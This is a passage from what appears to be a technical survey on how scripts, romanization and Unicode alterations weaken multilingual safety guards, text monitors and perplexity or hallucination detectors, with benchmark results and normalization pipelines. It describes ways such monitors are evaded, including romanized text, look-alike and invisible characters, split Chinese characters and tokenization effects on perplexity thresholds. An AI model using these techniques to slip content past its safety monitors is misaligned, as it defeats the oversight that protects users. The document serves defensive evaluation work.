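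All three guards get worse at separating safe from unsafe prompts when Bangla is written in Latin letters instead of Bangla script. A rough measure of this separation is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which falls from 42 points to 28 for Llama Guard 3, from 65 to 34 for PolyGuard, and from 59 to 32 for IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3 would appear to improve if only missed prompts were counted, but it also flags twenty times as many safe prompts. Most of its gain in detection comes from the "harmful" class, while its detection rate for severe prompts barely changes (63.5% in Bangla script and 63.1% in Latin letters).

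The miss rates count offensive prompts as unsafe, although these prompts ask for no harmful help and Kabir and colleagues expect chatbots to give useful replies to them in a separate test. Leaving them out changes little. On harmful and severe prompts alone, PolyGuard's miss rate still rises from 31% to 57% and IndicGuard's from 28% to 61%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Kabir and colleagues also asked six general-purpose models to classify the prompts. On average, the models misclassified 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. The rate rose only from 47.4% to 49.1% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, but from 49.2% to 87.8% for Cohere's Command A+. The romanized text therefore contains enough information for at least one model to classify it about as well as text in Bangla script, though Gemma did poorly on both.

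A prompt that a guard misses does harm only if the chatbot then complies. The team therefore collected the six models' answers to the harmful and severe prompts, had other language models judge them, and calculated how often a harmful answer would have got past each guard.

| Chatbot and filter | Bangla script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no filter | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PolyGuard | 20.3% | 32.4% |
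| GPT-4.1 mini, IndicGuard | 17.4% | 33.8% |
| Command A+, no filter | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| Command A+, PolyGuard | 20.3% | 11.5% |
| Command A+, IndicGuard | 16.8% | 10.6% |

Command A+ complies less often with romanized requests, apparently because it doesn't understand them. It also fails to give a suitable answer to three quarters of the romanized offensive prompts. GPT-4.1 mini understands romanized requests well enough to help, so it gives harmful answers to the additional requests that the guards miss. The danger is greatest when the guard can't process a written form that the chatbot understands.

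Longer input can't explain why the guards miss more in romanized Bangla, because romanization usually reduces the number of tokens. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), which tested language models on Bangla dialects, found that romanized text takes about a third as many tokens as the original on Llama 3.1's tokenizer, 40% as many on Qwen 3's and the same number on Gemma 4's. The guards come from the same three model families: Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3.1, PolyGuard from Qwen2.5 and IndicGuard from Gemma 3. If heavy splitting were the main obstacle, PolyGuard should have done better on romanized text. But a low token count does not guarantee meaningful tokens, since a tokenizer with few merges for romanized Bangla will cut it into pieces that suit English.

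Romanization can also discard information. Kabir and colleagues note that romanized Bangla has no standard spelling, that it often drops the difference between long and short vowels, and that several Bangla consonants are all written as "s". *5-Dialects-BN* used fixed rules to convert the text back to Bangla script before the guard read it, but this recovered almost none of the lost performance. That result does not prove the study's claim that romanization destroys information, because the rules left a character error rate of 14% to 21%, and a converter that used context might do better.

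### Training on several written forms

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own guard, which is called BanglaShield too. It is an encoder with 237 million parameters, far smaller than the guards in the table. They trained a separate version on each of the three written forms and another on all three together, then tested every version on every form.

The scores below are macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the guard's uses of that label that are right) with recall (the share of prompts with that label that it finds):

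F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average over the four labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test form | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

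A guard trained on Bangla script loses 48 points when the same requests are written in Latin letters, and one trained on Latin letters loses 36 points when they are written in Bangla script. The language, requests and number of training examples are the same, so the losses come from the change of written form. The team trained its main model only once, but the losses are far too large to be chance.

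The result is more surprising because the classifier was built on MuRIL, a Google encoder for Indian languages that had already been trained on pairs of texts in native and Latin script. That earlier training evidently wasn't enough for safety training in one script to carry over to the other.

A classifier trained on all three forms works well on each of them. The combined training set has 21,516 texts, compared with 7,172 in each single-form set, because it includes each request in all three forms. Developers can generate the extra texts automatically and reuse the existing safety labels, so this remedy takes little effort where they know which written forms their users prefer.

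### Weaknesses of the benchmark

The trained guard passes only 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 0.4% in Latin letters, but these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform on real traffic. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 come from the product reviews. A program inserted each negative review into one of about ten templates, such as a customer asking how to get help from a seller. The safe training examples come largely from the same source.

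This means a classifier could do well by recognizing the complaint template, without interpreting the requests. A rule that labeled every templated complaint safe and everything else unsafe would miss no unsafe prompts and would wrongly flag 122 of the 698 safe ones (17%). The trained guard must have learned more than this rule, because it also separates offensive, harmful and severe prompts, but recognizing the template could account for much of its near-zero miss rate.

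The templates also make false positives look rare. Almost any classifier can distinguish a complaint about a broken product from a request for a weapon, and the six general-purpose models labelled at least 99% of the reviews correctly in every written form. The benchmark has few hard negatives, which are harmless examples worded to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to store a poison safely. Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate of 19.8% on romanized prompts is also uncertain, because there are so few templates that misclassifying two or three of them could produce most of that figure.

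Another limitation is that one model produced all the romanized text and nobody checked it by hand, so its spelling is probably more regular than that of real users. BanglaShield's score of 84.4 on romanized prompts may therefore be too high, since it was trained on the same model's spellings. The other guards' scores could be too high or too low. Real users' varied spelling might cause these guards to make more errors, but it might also be closer to the web text their underlying models were trained on.

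These problems affect comparisons between written forms less than they affect the absolute rates, because each prompt serves as its own control and the share of templated reviews is the same in every form.

### Hard negatives in romanized Hindi

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard with much harder safe examples. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, public test suites of short statements that native speakers wrote or checked. The guards had to rank hateful statements without slurs or swear words above harmless ones that resemble hate, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to criticize it. The Hindi statements are in Latin letters.

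| Guard | AUROC, English | AUROC, Arabic | AUROC, romanized Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

All three guards perform close to chance on romanized Hindi, even though Hindi is one of PolyGuard's training languages. The larger Qwen3Guard is much better than the smaller one in English but no better in romanized Hindi. The test can't show that the script causes the poor results, because it doesn't include the same statements in Devanagari. The guards also do almost as badly on Arabic in its usual script. Native speakers labelled the Hindi statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements) of 0.92, so the text is readable.

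Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi statements, its lowest rate in any of the eleven languages, but missed 77.1% of the hateful ones, its highest rate. A test of false positives alone would be misleading here, because the classifier would seem to treat Hindi speakers better than speakers of the other ten languages.

One toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful Hindi statements, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones, and its AUROC was 0.64. It is therefore weak evidence for Sabadin and colleagues' claim that a guard can still work on romanized Hindi. The guards were also tested outside their usual task, since their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech. All three authors have roles at a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour online, though they tested none of its products.

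### Urdu and English labels

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026), a study of Urdu, seems at first to contradict the Bangla results. People normally write Urdu in Nastaliq, a form of the Arabic script, but many type it in Latin letters. The study had five general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translate each post into English and label the translation.

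The study measured label instability, the share of posts whose label changed after translation. It ranged from 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The "Missed-in-Urdu" rate is the share of all posts that a model called normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English. It ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Labels were most stable for the two datasets in Latin letters, one of romanized Urdu and one of romanized Urdu mixed with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Latin letters may narrow the gap because romanized text shares more tokens with English.

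In *BanglaShield*, by contrast, Latin letters made detection worse. The two results are compatible, because the Urdu study compares different posts in the two scripts, with different sources and labels. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a model misunderstands a romanized post, its translation may lose the harmful meaning too. The model then labels both versions "normal", and the post counts as stable. The "Missed-in-Urdu" rate treats the English label as correct, so a harmless post that sounds hostile in translation counts as a miss.

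Translation quality also affects the results. Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test for three models on a sample of 125 posts, using independent translations. Label instability was 9.6% to 14.4% with the models' own translations, 12.0% to 15.2% with Google Translate, and 19.2% to 24.8% with Meta's NLLB-200. The Urdu posts were the same each time, so much of the instability can come from the translator. The study is evidence that moderation labels depend on the language in which a model receives a post, but it doesn't isolate the effect of script.

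### The language of the policy

A guard's input also includes its instructions. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test by the company Mozilla.ai, varied the language of the safety policy but not the text under review. The team wrote 30 English questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask a chatbot, and translated them into Farsi, which uses the Arabic script. Three chatbots answered all 60 questions. Three guards then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning.

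A guard called Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. A guard based on GPT-5-nano, which gives only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on 10% to 21% of them. The third, FlowJudge, changed its score by two points or more on at most 3.3%. FlowJudge's scores may have changed less only because it gave nearly everything a high score. It also scored Farsi answers 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than a bilingual human judge did, compared with about 0.4 points higher for English answers.

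The team ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of Glider's changes could be random variation between runs. The human baseline comes from one person, who was also an author. Language and script change together, so the test doesn't show which matters more. Still, it varies the language of the policy, which most benchmarks don't. An operator who translates a policy for local staff may change a guard's verdicts without changing anything that users see.

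### Coverage through translated examples

Like the Qwen Team, PolyGuard and CREST made up for the shortage of labelled examples by translating existing ones and keeping the labels. PolyGuard's training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Of these, 1.47 million were machine-translated from English, and most of the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. Human raters gave a sample of the translations an average of 81 out of 100 for quality, and the safety labels nearly always still applied. PolyGuard did not extend the method to low-resource languages for lack of good enough translation models.

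The PolyGuard paper also reports scores for versions of the model trained on only one kind of data. The first column below is the F1 score on the paper's own test set, which consists of translations. The second is the detection rate on other public datasets, mostly of toxic comments and harmful prompts.

| Training data (Qwen2.5 version) | Translated test set | Other public datasets |
|---|---|---|
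| Translations only | 85.0 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 81.3 |

Translated training data appear indispensable on the translated test set but slightly worse than real conversations on the other. The comparison is rough because the two test sets also differ in content and scoring, but it suggests that a translated test overstates how well a guard trained on translations performs.

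CREST uses translation more sparingly. Bansal and Mishra translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a multilingual encoder from Meta. They averaged the vectors for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They then chose 13 languages with plenty of data, one or two from each cluster, and trained the guard on about 30,000 English examples and their translations into these languages. For the other languages, the guard relies on their similarity to a trained language.

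The approach appears to work across scripts. A version trained only on Hindi, in Devanagari, averaged an F1 of 86.1 on Sindhi, which is usually written in Arabic script, while a version trained on Sindhi averaged 85.6. The full guard's training set had no examples in Georgian or Thai script, but it averaged 85.0 on Georgian and 84.7 on Thai, compared with 86.3 on English.

These averages overstate the transfer. Four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything in a script it couldn't read would score perfectly on them and seem to transfer very well. On the two test sets that include safe prompts, Thai trails English by 7.4 points rather than 1.6. JBB-Behaviors, one of these two, is half harmful and half harmless prompts, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7. CREST scores 78.1 on it in English and 68.6 in Thai.

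Even so, the Georgian score falls by only about three points on the two mixed test sets, far less than the 48 points the Bangla guard lost between scripts. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since one task has two labels and the other four. A likely reason for the difference is that XLM-R had already learned Georgian in its ordinary script before the safety training began. On this view, the size of the drop depends on whether the underlying model already connects a written form with the others, not on whether the texts use the same alphabet.

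Translated data can't test how well a classifier handles informal writing. A translation system normally produces a language's standard script and spelling, so a translated Hindi benchmark will contain Devanagari and almost no Hindi typed in Latin letters. Translating the benchmark into more languages leaves the same gap in each. Bramhecha and colleagues made IndicGuard's Bangla data with Google Translate, and on their translated test set the guard's F1 was 0.88 for Bangla and 0.89 for English. Those similar scores did not indicate that the guard would let through 62.9% of unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla.

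Translated test sets also omit requests that nobody would have written in English. The *BanglaShield* test set includes 108 prompts from a source based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. When these prompts were in Bangla script, the six general-purpose models chose the correct label out of four for only 9.0% of them, the lowest figure for any source. The figure for the largest source of translated or adapted prompts was 36.4%.

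## Altered characters and text normalization

Even in English, changing a single character can split a word into more tokens. The toy tokenizer described earlier makes "low" one token by merging l with o, then "lo" with w. If the middle letter is replaced with the Cyrillic о, which looks the same in most fonts, neither merge applies, and a byte-level tokenizer produces three or four tokens. The token for "low" appears in many training sentences, but this sequence almost never does, so a model may fail to recognize a word that looks normal to a reader.

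*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how the tokenizers of three English encoders handle altered words. All three split the words into pieces instead of replacing them with an unknown token, so a model could still learn to recognize them.

Four kinds of alteration have this effect, and ordinary users produce all of them:

| Alteration | What changes | An innocent source |
|---|---|---|
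| Look-alike letters | A letter has the code point of another letter that looks the same | Persian text that mixes Arabic and Persian versions of a letter |
| Invisible characters | The text contains characters that take up no room on screen | Persian spelling, many emoji |
| Inserted spaces | A word falls into two or more parts | Typing errors |
| Informal spelling | Digits replace letters, letters repeat or accents disappear | Chat messages |

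Informal phonetic spelling can also fragment the words that matter most to a safety classifier.

Arabic and Persian have separate code points for the letter kaf, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) notes that Persian text collections mix the two. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) searched for keywords in texts written in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan. Mismatched letters left six categories with no matches, including school closures, which 442 of the texts mentioned. The program gave no error message. A safety filter based on a list of forbidden words could fail in the same way, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

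Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep two letters from connecting. Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi (2020) point out in *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* that people confuse it with the space because the two keys are next to each other on many phone keyboards. In English, people decorate social media posts with emoji and letters from Unicode's mathematical alphabets. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, gives a decorated sentence that a reader would count as eight words but language research software counts as 9 to 13. Language models can produce unusual characters too. In 2025, a company noticed that two OpenAI models were leaving narrow no-break spaces in long answers, and OpenAI called this a side effect of training.

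### Polish and Chinese classifiers

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) measured how such changes affect a small Polish safety classifier of the same name, which looks for hate, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without canonicalization, which here meant replacing look-alike characters, closing up spaced-out words, shortening repeated letters and turning digits back into letters. The flip rate is the share of the classifier's label decisions that differ from those on the unaltered prompts.

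| Alteration | Flips, no canonicalization | Flips, with canonicalization | Macro-F1, without | Macro-F1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Several combined | 12.4% | 7.8% | 0.343 | 0.426 |
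| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0.405 | 0.473 |

Macro-F1 on the unaltered prompts was 0.496, so canonicalization recovered about three quarters of the average loss. But it reversed the researchers' own changes, so the result doesn't predict how well it would work against someone who adapts to it. The test also doesn't measure the effect on safe text, since all 520 prompts are harmful.

The classifier's training data included look-alike characters, digits in place of letters and missing accents, and these alterations caused the fewest flips. Inserted spaces and repeated letters, which were not in the training data, caused more. This is consistent with classifiers being able to learn to handle altered text, although some alterations may simply be more destructive than others.

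A writer can alter the shape of a Chinese character. For example, 加 ("add") consists of 力 on the left and 口 on the right. If the two parts are written as separate characters, a reader can still work out the original, but a tokenizer treats them as two unrelated characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 general-purpose models on 980 Chinese texts with characters split in this way or with parts replaced by similar symbols from other scripts. Two annotators who saw each altered character without context identified the original 99.13% of the time.

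Over 176,916 comparisons between an original text and its altered version, the models' miss rate on harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points and their false-positive rate by 4.7 points. The models kept only 75.7% of their originally correct decisions, but their overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. Much of the change therefore comes from decisions flipping in both directions, probably on borderline cases. Human annotators also found the texts hard to label, and their agreement before they reconciled their differences was only 0.333 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

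The effect of altering text depended on which words were changed. Wang and colleagues marked the words on which each label depended, such as an insult or the name of a targeted group. Models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only these words changed, 81.6% when only the surrounding text changed and 68.3% when both did. The false-positive rate rose by about 5 points in either of the first two cases, so altering even the less important text made models more likely to call a harmless message harmful. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing as evidence of harm, since dialect, creative typography and noisy text all look unusual.

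Tokenization can't fully explain these failures. Ten of the models could also read images, which don't pass through the text tokenizer. On a smaller, more carefully balanced set of texts, the models kept 76.2% of their correct decisions when given symbols from other scripts as text and 80.7% when given them as a picture. For split characters, they did worse with pictures (78.1%) than with text (83.6%). Telling the models to expect disguised characters helped by only one or two points.

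### Normalization step by step

Canonicalization can convert a whole text to another script, but most pipelines only standardize individual characters, which is usually called normalization.

Unicode can represent some characters in more than one way. For instance, Å can be one code point or an A followed by a combining ring. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms that remove such differences. NFC combines letters and marks where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace stylistic variants with the plain character. The first two rows below come from *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating automatic transcription.

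| Character | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å | Å | A + ring | Å | A + ring |
| 𝔗 (mathematical letter) | 𝔗 | 𝔗 | T | T |
| Cyrillic а | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Zero-width non-joiner | no change | no change | no change | no change |

NFC is safe for nearly all text. NFKC and NFKD can change meaning, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium says they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

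None of the four forms turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied watermarks that hide a signal in text by swapping characters. It found that NFKC removed 96% of the differences between a character and its stylistic variants but left 93% of look-alike pairs from different scripts distinct.

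A pipeline therefore also needs look-alike folding, which replaces each listed character with the one it resembles. Unicode publishes a long list of look-alikes, originally meant to catch fake domain names. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared it with a table of 47 pairs, using English documents and nine detectors of AI-written text. The full list replaced 98.0% of the look-alikes in altered documents and the short table 61.8%, but detection recovered about equally well with either. The full list also rewrote 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human writing. The short table caused no such increase. One reason for the difference is that Unicode's list groups many characters under a single letter, so a look-alike of capital I can be replaced with a lowercase l.

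Another step deletes invisible characters. The same study tested a detector that scores a document by the average log-probability of its tokens. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 1% of unaltered human documents as AI-written. After a program inserted invisible characters, it flagged 98%. Deleting the characters brought the rate back to 1%. Some other detectors flagged almost none of the same altered documents, so one kind of alteration can cause false alarms in one monitor and misses in another.

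Mady and colleagues put these operations into a pipeline for their own detector of AI-written English text. It works in this order:

1. Replace Cyrillic, Greek and full-width look-alikes with Latin letters.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions with plain keyboard characters.
3. Apply NFKD, delete the combining marks that this separates from their letters, and recombine what remains with NFC.
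4. Delete all "format characters", a Unicode category that includes the invisible joiners and the marks that control text direction.
5. Collapse runs of spaces into one.

The pipeline has no learned parameters and takes very little time.

### Normalizing training data

Developers can normalize the text they train a monitor on, the text it receives in use (called normalizing at inference), or both. Mady and colleagues trained one version of their detector on original data and another on normalized data, then tested each with and without normalizing at inference. The table gives the share of AI-written texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The test set includes twelve variants of the texts, most of them altered.

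| Training data | Raw text at inference | Normalized text at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Normalizing text at inference helped both detectors, but normalizing the training data made both worse. The training data contained altered copies of many documents. Normalization made some of these copies identical to the originals, and the pipeline then discarded them as duplicates, leaving only 1,223 distinct texts in a sample of 1,892. This removed examples from which a detector could have learned to read text with look-alike or invisible characters.

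The detector trained on normalized data failed most clearly on raw text, where it found 11% of the AI-written texts with look-alike characters and 1% of those with invisible characters. Training on raw data raised these figures to 86% and 74%, and adding normalization at inference raised both to 97%.

The evidence for keeping training data raw is weaker when developers normalize text at inference. The difference between training on raw and normalized data is then only two points, while three training runs that differed only in random seed varied by more than ten. A second version of the detector, with extra handcrafted features, showed a gap of seven points in the same direction. Keeping the altered examples is also practical because no folding table is complete, so some altered characters will still reach the monitor.

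### Damage to other scripts

Normalization left the detector's AUROC unchanged to four decimal places on two English test sets without altered characters. Mady and colleagues tested only English and say they don't know whether their method works on non-Latin scripts. Three of the method's steps would damage text in those scripts.

**Combining marks in Devanagari.** Unicode divides combining marks into nonspacing (Mn), spacing (Mc) and enclosing (Me) marks. In English these are mostly accents on borrowed words, and café is still readable as cafe. Hindi vowel signs are also combining marks, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits words at them.

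The Hindi word उदाहरण (udāharaṇ, "example") has six code points:

| Character | Sound | Category |
|---|---|---|
| उ | u | letter |
| द | da | letter |
| ा | ā | spacing mark (Mc) |
| ह | ha | letter |
| र | ra | letter |
| ण | ṇa | letter |

The text normalizer for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, replaces characters in all three Unicode mark categories, including Hindi vowel signs, with spaces. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, show that it turns the Hindi word उदाहरण ("example") into उद हरण, and the second piece is a Hindi word for abduction. If a safety monitor used this normalizer, it could receive the word for abduction in a harmless request for an example.

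Mady and colleagues' pipeline deletes only nonspacing marks, so it would leave उदाहरण intact. It would still damage other words, because several common Hindi vowel signs are nonspacing. For example, फूल (phūl, "flower") would lose its ū and become फल (phal, "fruit"), and later stages of a monitor could not distinguish the two words.

Whisper's normalizer barely changes Finnish because it first applies NFKC, which makes ä a single letter before the normalizer removes marks. Manohar and colleagues compared one sentence per language before and after normalization, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. English scored 0.97, Finnish 0.95 and Hindi 0.38, while Tamil, Malayalam and Thai each scored 0.

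Developers might not notice the damage, because it can make a system look better. When the team normalized both Whisper's transcripts and the correct ones, the measured word error rate for Hindi fell by 21.9 percentage points. Whisper had not recognized more words, but the normalizer had broken the words in both sets of transcripts into short pieces, which matched more often. A safety benchmark scored only on normalized text could hide the same kind of loss.

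**Joiners in Persian.** The Persian for "houses" is خانه‌ها, with a zero-width non-joiner before the plural ending. Deleting all format characters gives خانهها, joining the ending to the noun. The two forms look different on screen, and a tokenizer may split them differently. The Afghan study recommends replacing the non-joiner with a space, which produces a third form. In that study, 38% of the texts contained the non-joiner, so the choice affects much ordinary writing.

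The harm to a monitor may be modest, however. According to *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025), informal writers often leave out the non-joiner or type a space instead. A model trained on Persian web text has therefore probably seen all three forms. Deleting a related character, the zero-width joiner, affects emoji because it combines several emoji into one picture. Without it, the emoji of a woman juggling becomes a juggler followed by a female sign.

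**Cyrillic letters in Russian.** The Russian word город ("city") contains two Cyrillic о's and a р, which look like the Latin letters o and p. If a pipeline replaces them with those Latin letters, the result is гopoд, with Cyrillic letters at both ends and Latin ones in the middle. Its tokens are then unlikely to resemble those of the original, as happens when look-alike letters are substituted into an English word. Some short words become English words, such as сор ("litter"), which turns into "cop". None of the studies above measured how this affects a Russian safety monitor, but any pipeline that replaces every Cyrillic letter on its look-alike list will alter most Russian sentences in this way.

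A safer pipeline would choose its steps by script. It could fold look-alike letters only in words that mix two scripts, which would repair an English word with one Cyrillic letter and leave the Russian word город unchanged. It could keep combining marks in Indic scripts and joiners in Persian. Indic text needs its own normalization because its writers also encode the same word in different ways. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025), rules designed for each script changed 4.36% of 312,500 words across 17 languages.

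Look-alike folding will still protect some scripts better than others. Nemecek and colleagues note that Unicode's list of look-alikes is sparse for Indic and East Asian scripts. But these scripts also seem to have fewer look-alikes, so the shorter list may not leave them more exposed. Split Chinese characters are harder to repair because the parts, such as 力 and 口, can be ordinary characters themselves. A program that joined these two whenever they appeared side by side would also damage text where the writer intended two separate characters.

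## Monitors that read token probabilities

The score of a logit-level monitor depends on how many tokens a text becomes. A language model gives each token a probability p that depends on the tokens before it. The logarithm of p is the token's log-probability, and −ln p is its surprise, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the n tokens of a text:

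perplexity = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n)

Entropy, introduced earlier, is the expected surprise of the next token.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google, 2025) describes a filter that uses perplexity to detect attacks. The filter computes the perplexity of the whole message, or the average surprise in each window of a fixed number of tokens, and refuses the message if the value is above a threshold. Some attacks, generated by an optimization program, contain strings of unrelated words, which have high perplexity. The filter worked very well against an attack of this kind and poorly against one that used readable sentences. The report warns that code and mathematics also have high perplexity and may cause false alarms. Text in a language that was rare in the model's training data could cause them too.

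### Sixty nats in 20 or 60 tokens

Suppose that 20 Amharic letters have a surprise of 3 nats each, or 60 nats in total. If each letter is one token, the average is 3 nats per token and the perplexity is about 20. If the tokenizer splits each letter into its three bytes and the total stays the same, the average is 1 nat per token and the perplexity is about 2.7. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 10 would flag the first version and pass the second, although the text is identical.

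The total can stay the same because the surprises of the three bytes, which are rarely equal, add up to the surprise of the letter. Every Amharic letter starts with the byte E1, so in the middle of an Amharic word that byte adds almost nothing. Only six values can follow it, so the surprise of the second byte averages at most 1.8 nats. The third byte identifies the letter, and in a common word the earlier letters make even that byte easy to predict. If a message switches from English to Amharic, the first E1 is surprising, but it rules out most of what could come next.

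Unfamiliar text raises perplexity. A model that has seen little Amharic predicts Amharic words badly, so the total surprise rises. If the 60 byte tokens had a total surprise of 180 nats, the perplexity would be back at 20. Because heavy splitting lowers perplexity, the net effect has to be measured separately for each model and language.

With o200k_base, a window of a given number of tokens covers about nine times as many words of English as of N'Ko, so the N'Ko average is based on much less text. A detector that adds up excess entropy, like the one Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe, would also reach its limit after fewer words of N'Ko than of English if the excess per token were the same.

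### Tokens, bytes, characters or whole sentences

Dividing a sentence's total surprise by something other than its token count can reverse a comparison between languages. The numbers below are invented, but the token premium of 6 is realistic for Amharic. An English sentence has a total surprise of 60 nats, and its Amharic translation has 90.

| Unit | Units in English | Nats per unit | Units in Amharic | Nats per unit |
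|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 20 | 3.00 | 120 | 0.75 |
| Byte | 100 | 0.60 | 160 | 0.56 |
| Character | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Whole sentence | 1 | 60 | 1 | 90 |

Amharic looks a quarter as surprising as English per token, about as surprising per byte, and two and a half times as surprising per character.

Bytes are a good unit for comparing two models on the same text, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They work less well for comparing languages, since an Ethiopic letter takes three bytes and a Latin letter takes one. Counting characters removes that difference, but some characters carry more content than others. An Ethiopic letter stands for a consonant and a vowel together, and a Chinese character can be a whole word. Comparing whole translated sentences is fairest, although a model may assign lower probabilities to a translation because it is awkward.

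Parallel text is useful for testing a filter, but a live message has no translation to compare it with. An operator can instead score harmless messages in each language and script, and use those scores to set a separate threshold for each. Token, byte and character counts rise roughly together within one language, so the choice of unit matters most when a single threshold covers several languages.

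### Hallucination detectors outside English

Nobody seems to have published a test of perplexity-based input filters outside English. Researchers have tested hallucination detectors, which use similar quantities to find false answers that a model presents as fact.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions in five languages. One of their detectors uses semantic entropy. It collects several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. High entropy means the answers differ in meaning, which suggests the model is guessing. The table gives the detector's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

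| Question | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a place | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Country of a place | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Official language | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors' performance drops much less than the models' accuracy, which fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu on questions about capitals. This comparison understates the detectors' loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On capitals, semantic entropy's margin over guessing fell by more than half, from 0.21 to 0.09, which is close to the models' loss of two thirds. On questions about official languages, semantic entropy did no worse in Hindi or Urdu than in English, so a change of script doesn't always weaken it.

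The same study measured the entropy of the first token of each answer. For questions about capital cities, the average over three models was 0.36 in English, 1.01 in Hindi, 1.38 in Urdu and 1.47 in Bengali. Datta and colleagues suggest that splitting words into many tokens forces the model to choose from a larger and less familiar set of tokens. But the vocabulary is the same size in every language. The models also gave fewer correct answers in the other three languages than in English, and uncertainty about the answer would raise the entropy by itself.

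The average hides large differences between models. On the country questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had lower entropy in Hindi than in English (0.35 against 0.49), although it answered only 37% of the questions correctly in Hindi and 77% in English. A monitor with one entropy threshold for both languages would treat the Hindi answers as more reliable.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) reports a similar problem of scale in Arabic. Token probabilities in six models were lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, so scaling the Arabic values by English averages distorted them. The researchers rescaled each language separately. They attribute the difference to Arabic's complex word forms but did not test that explanation. Token probabilities were also less consistent across languages and datasets than the other two kinds of signal they compared, both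 of which came from inside the model.

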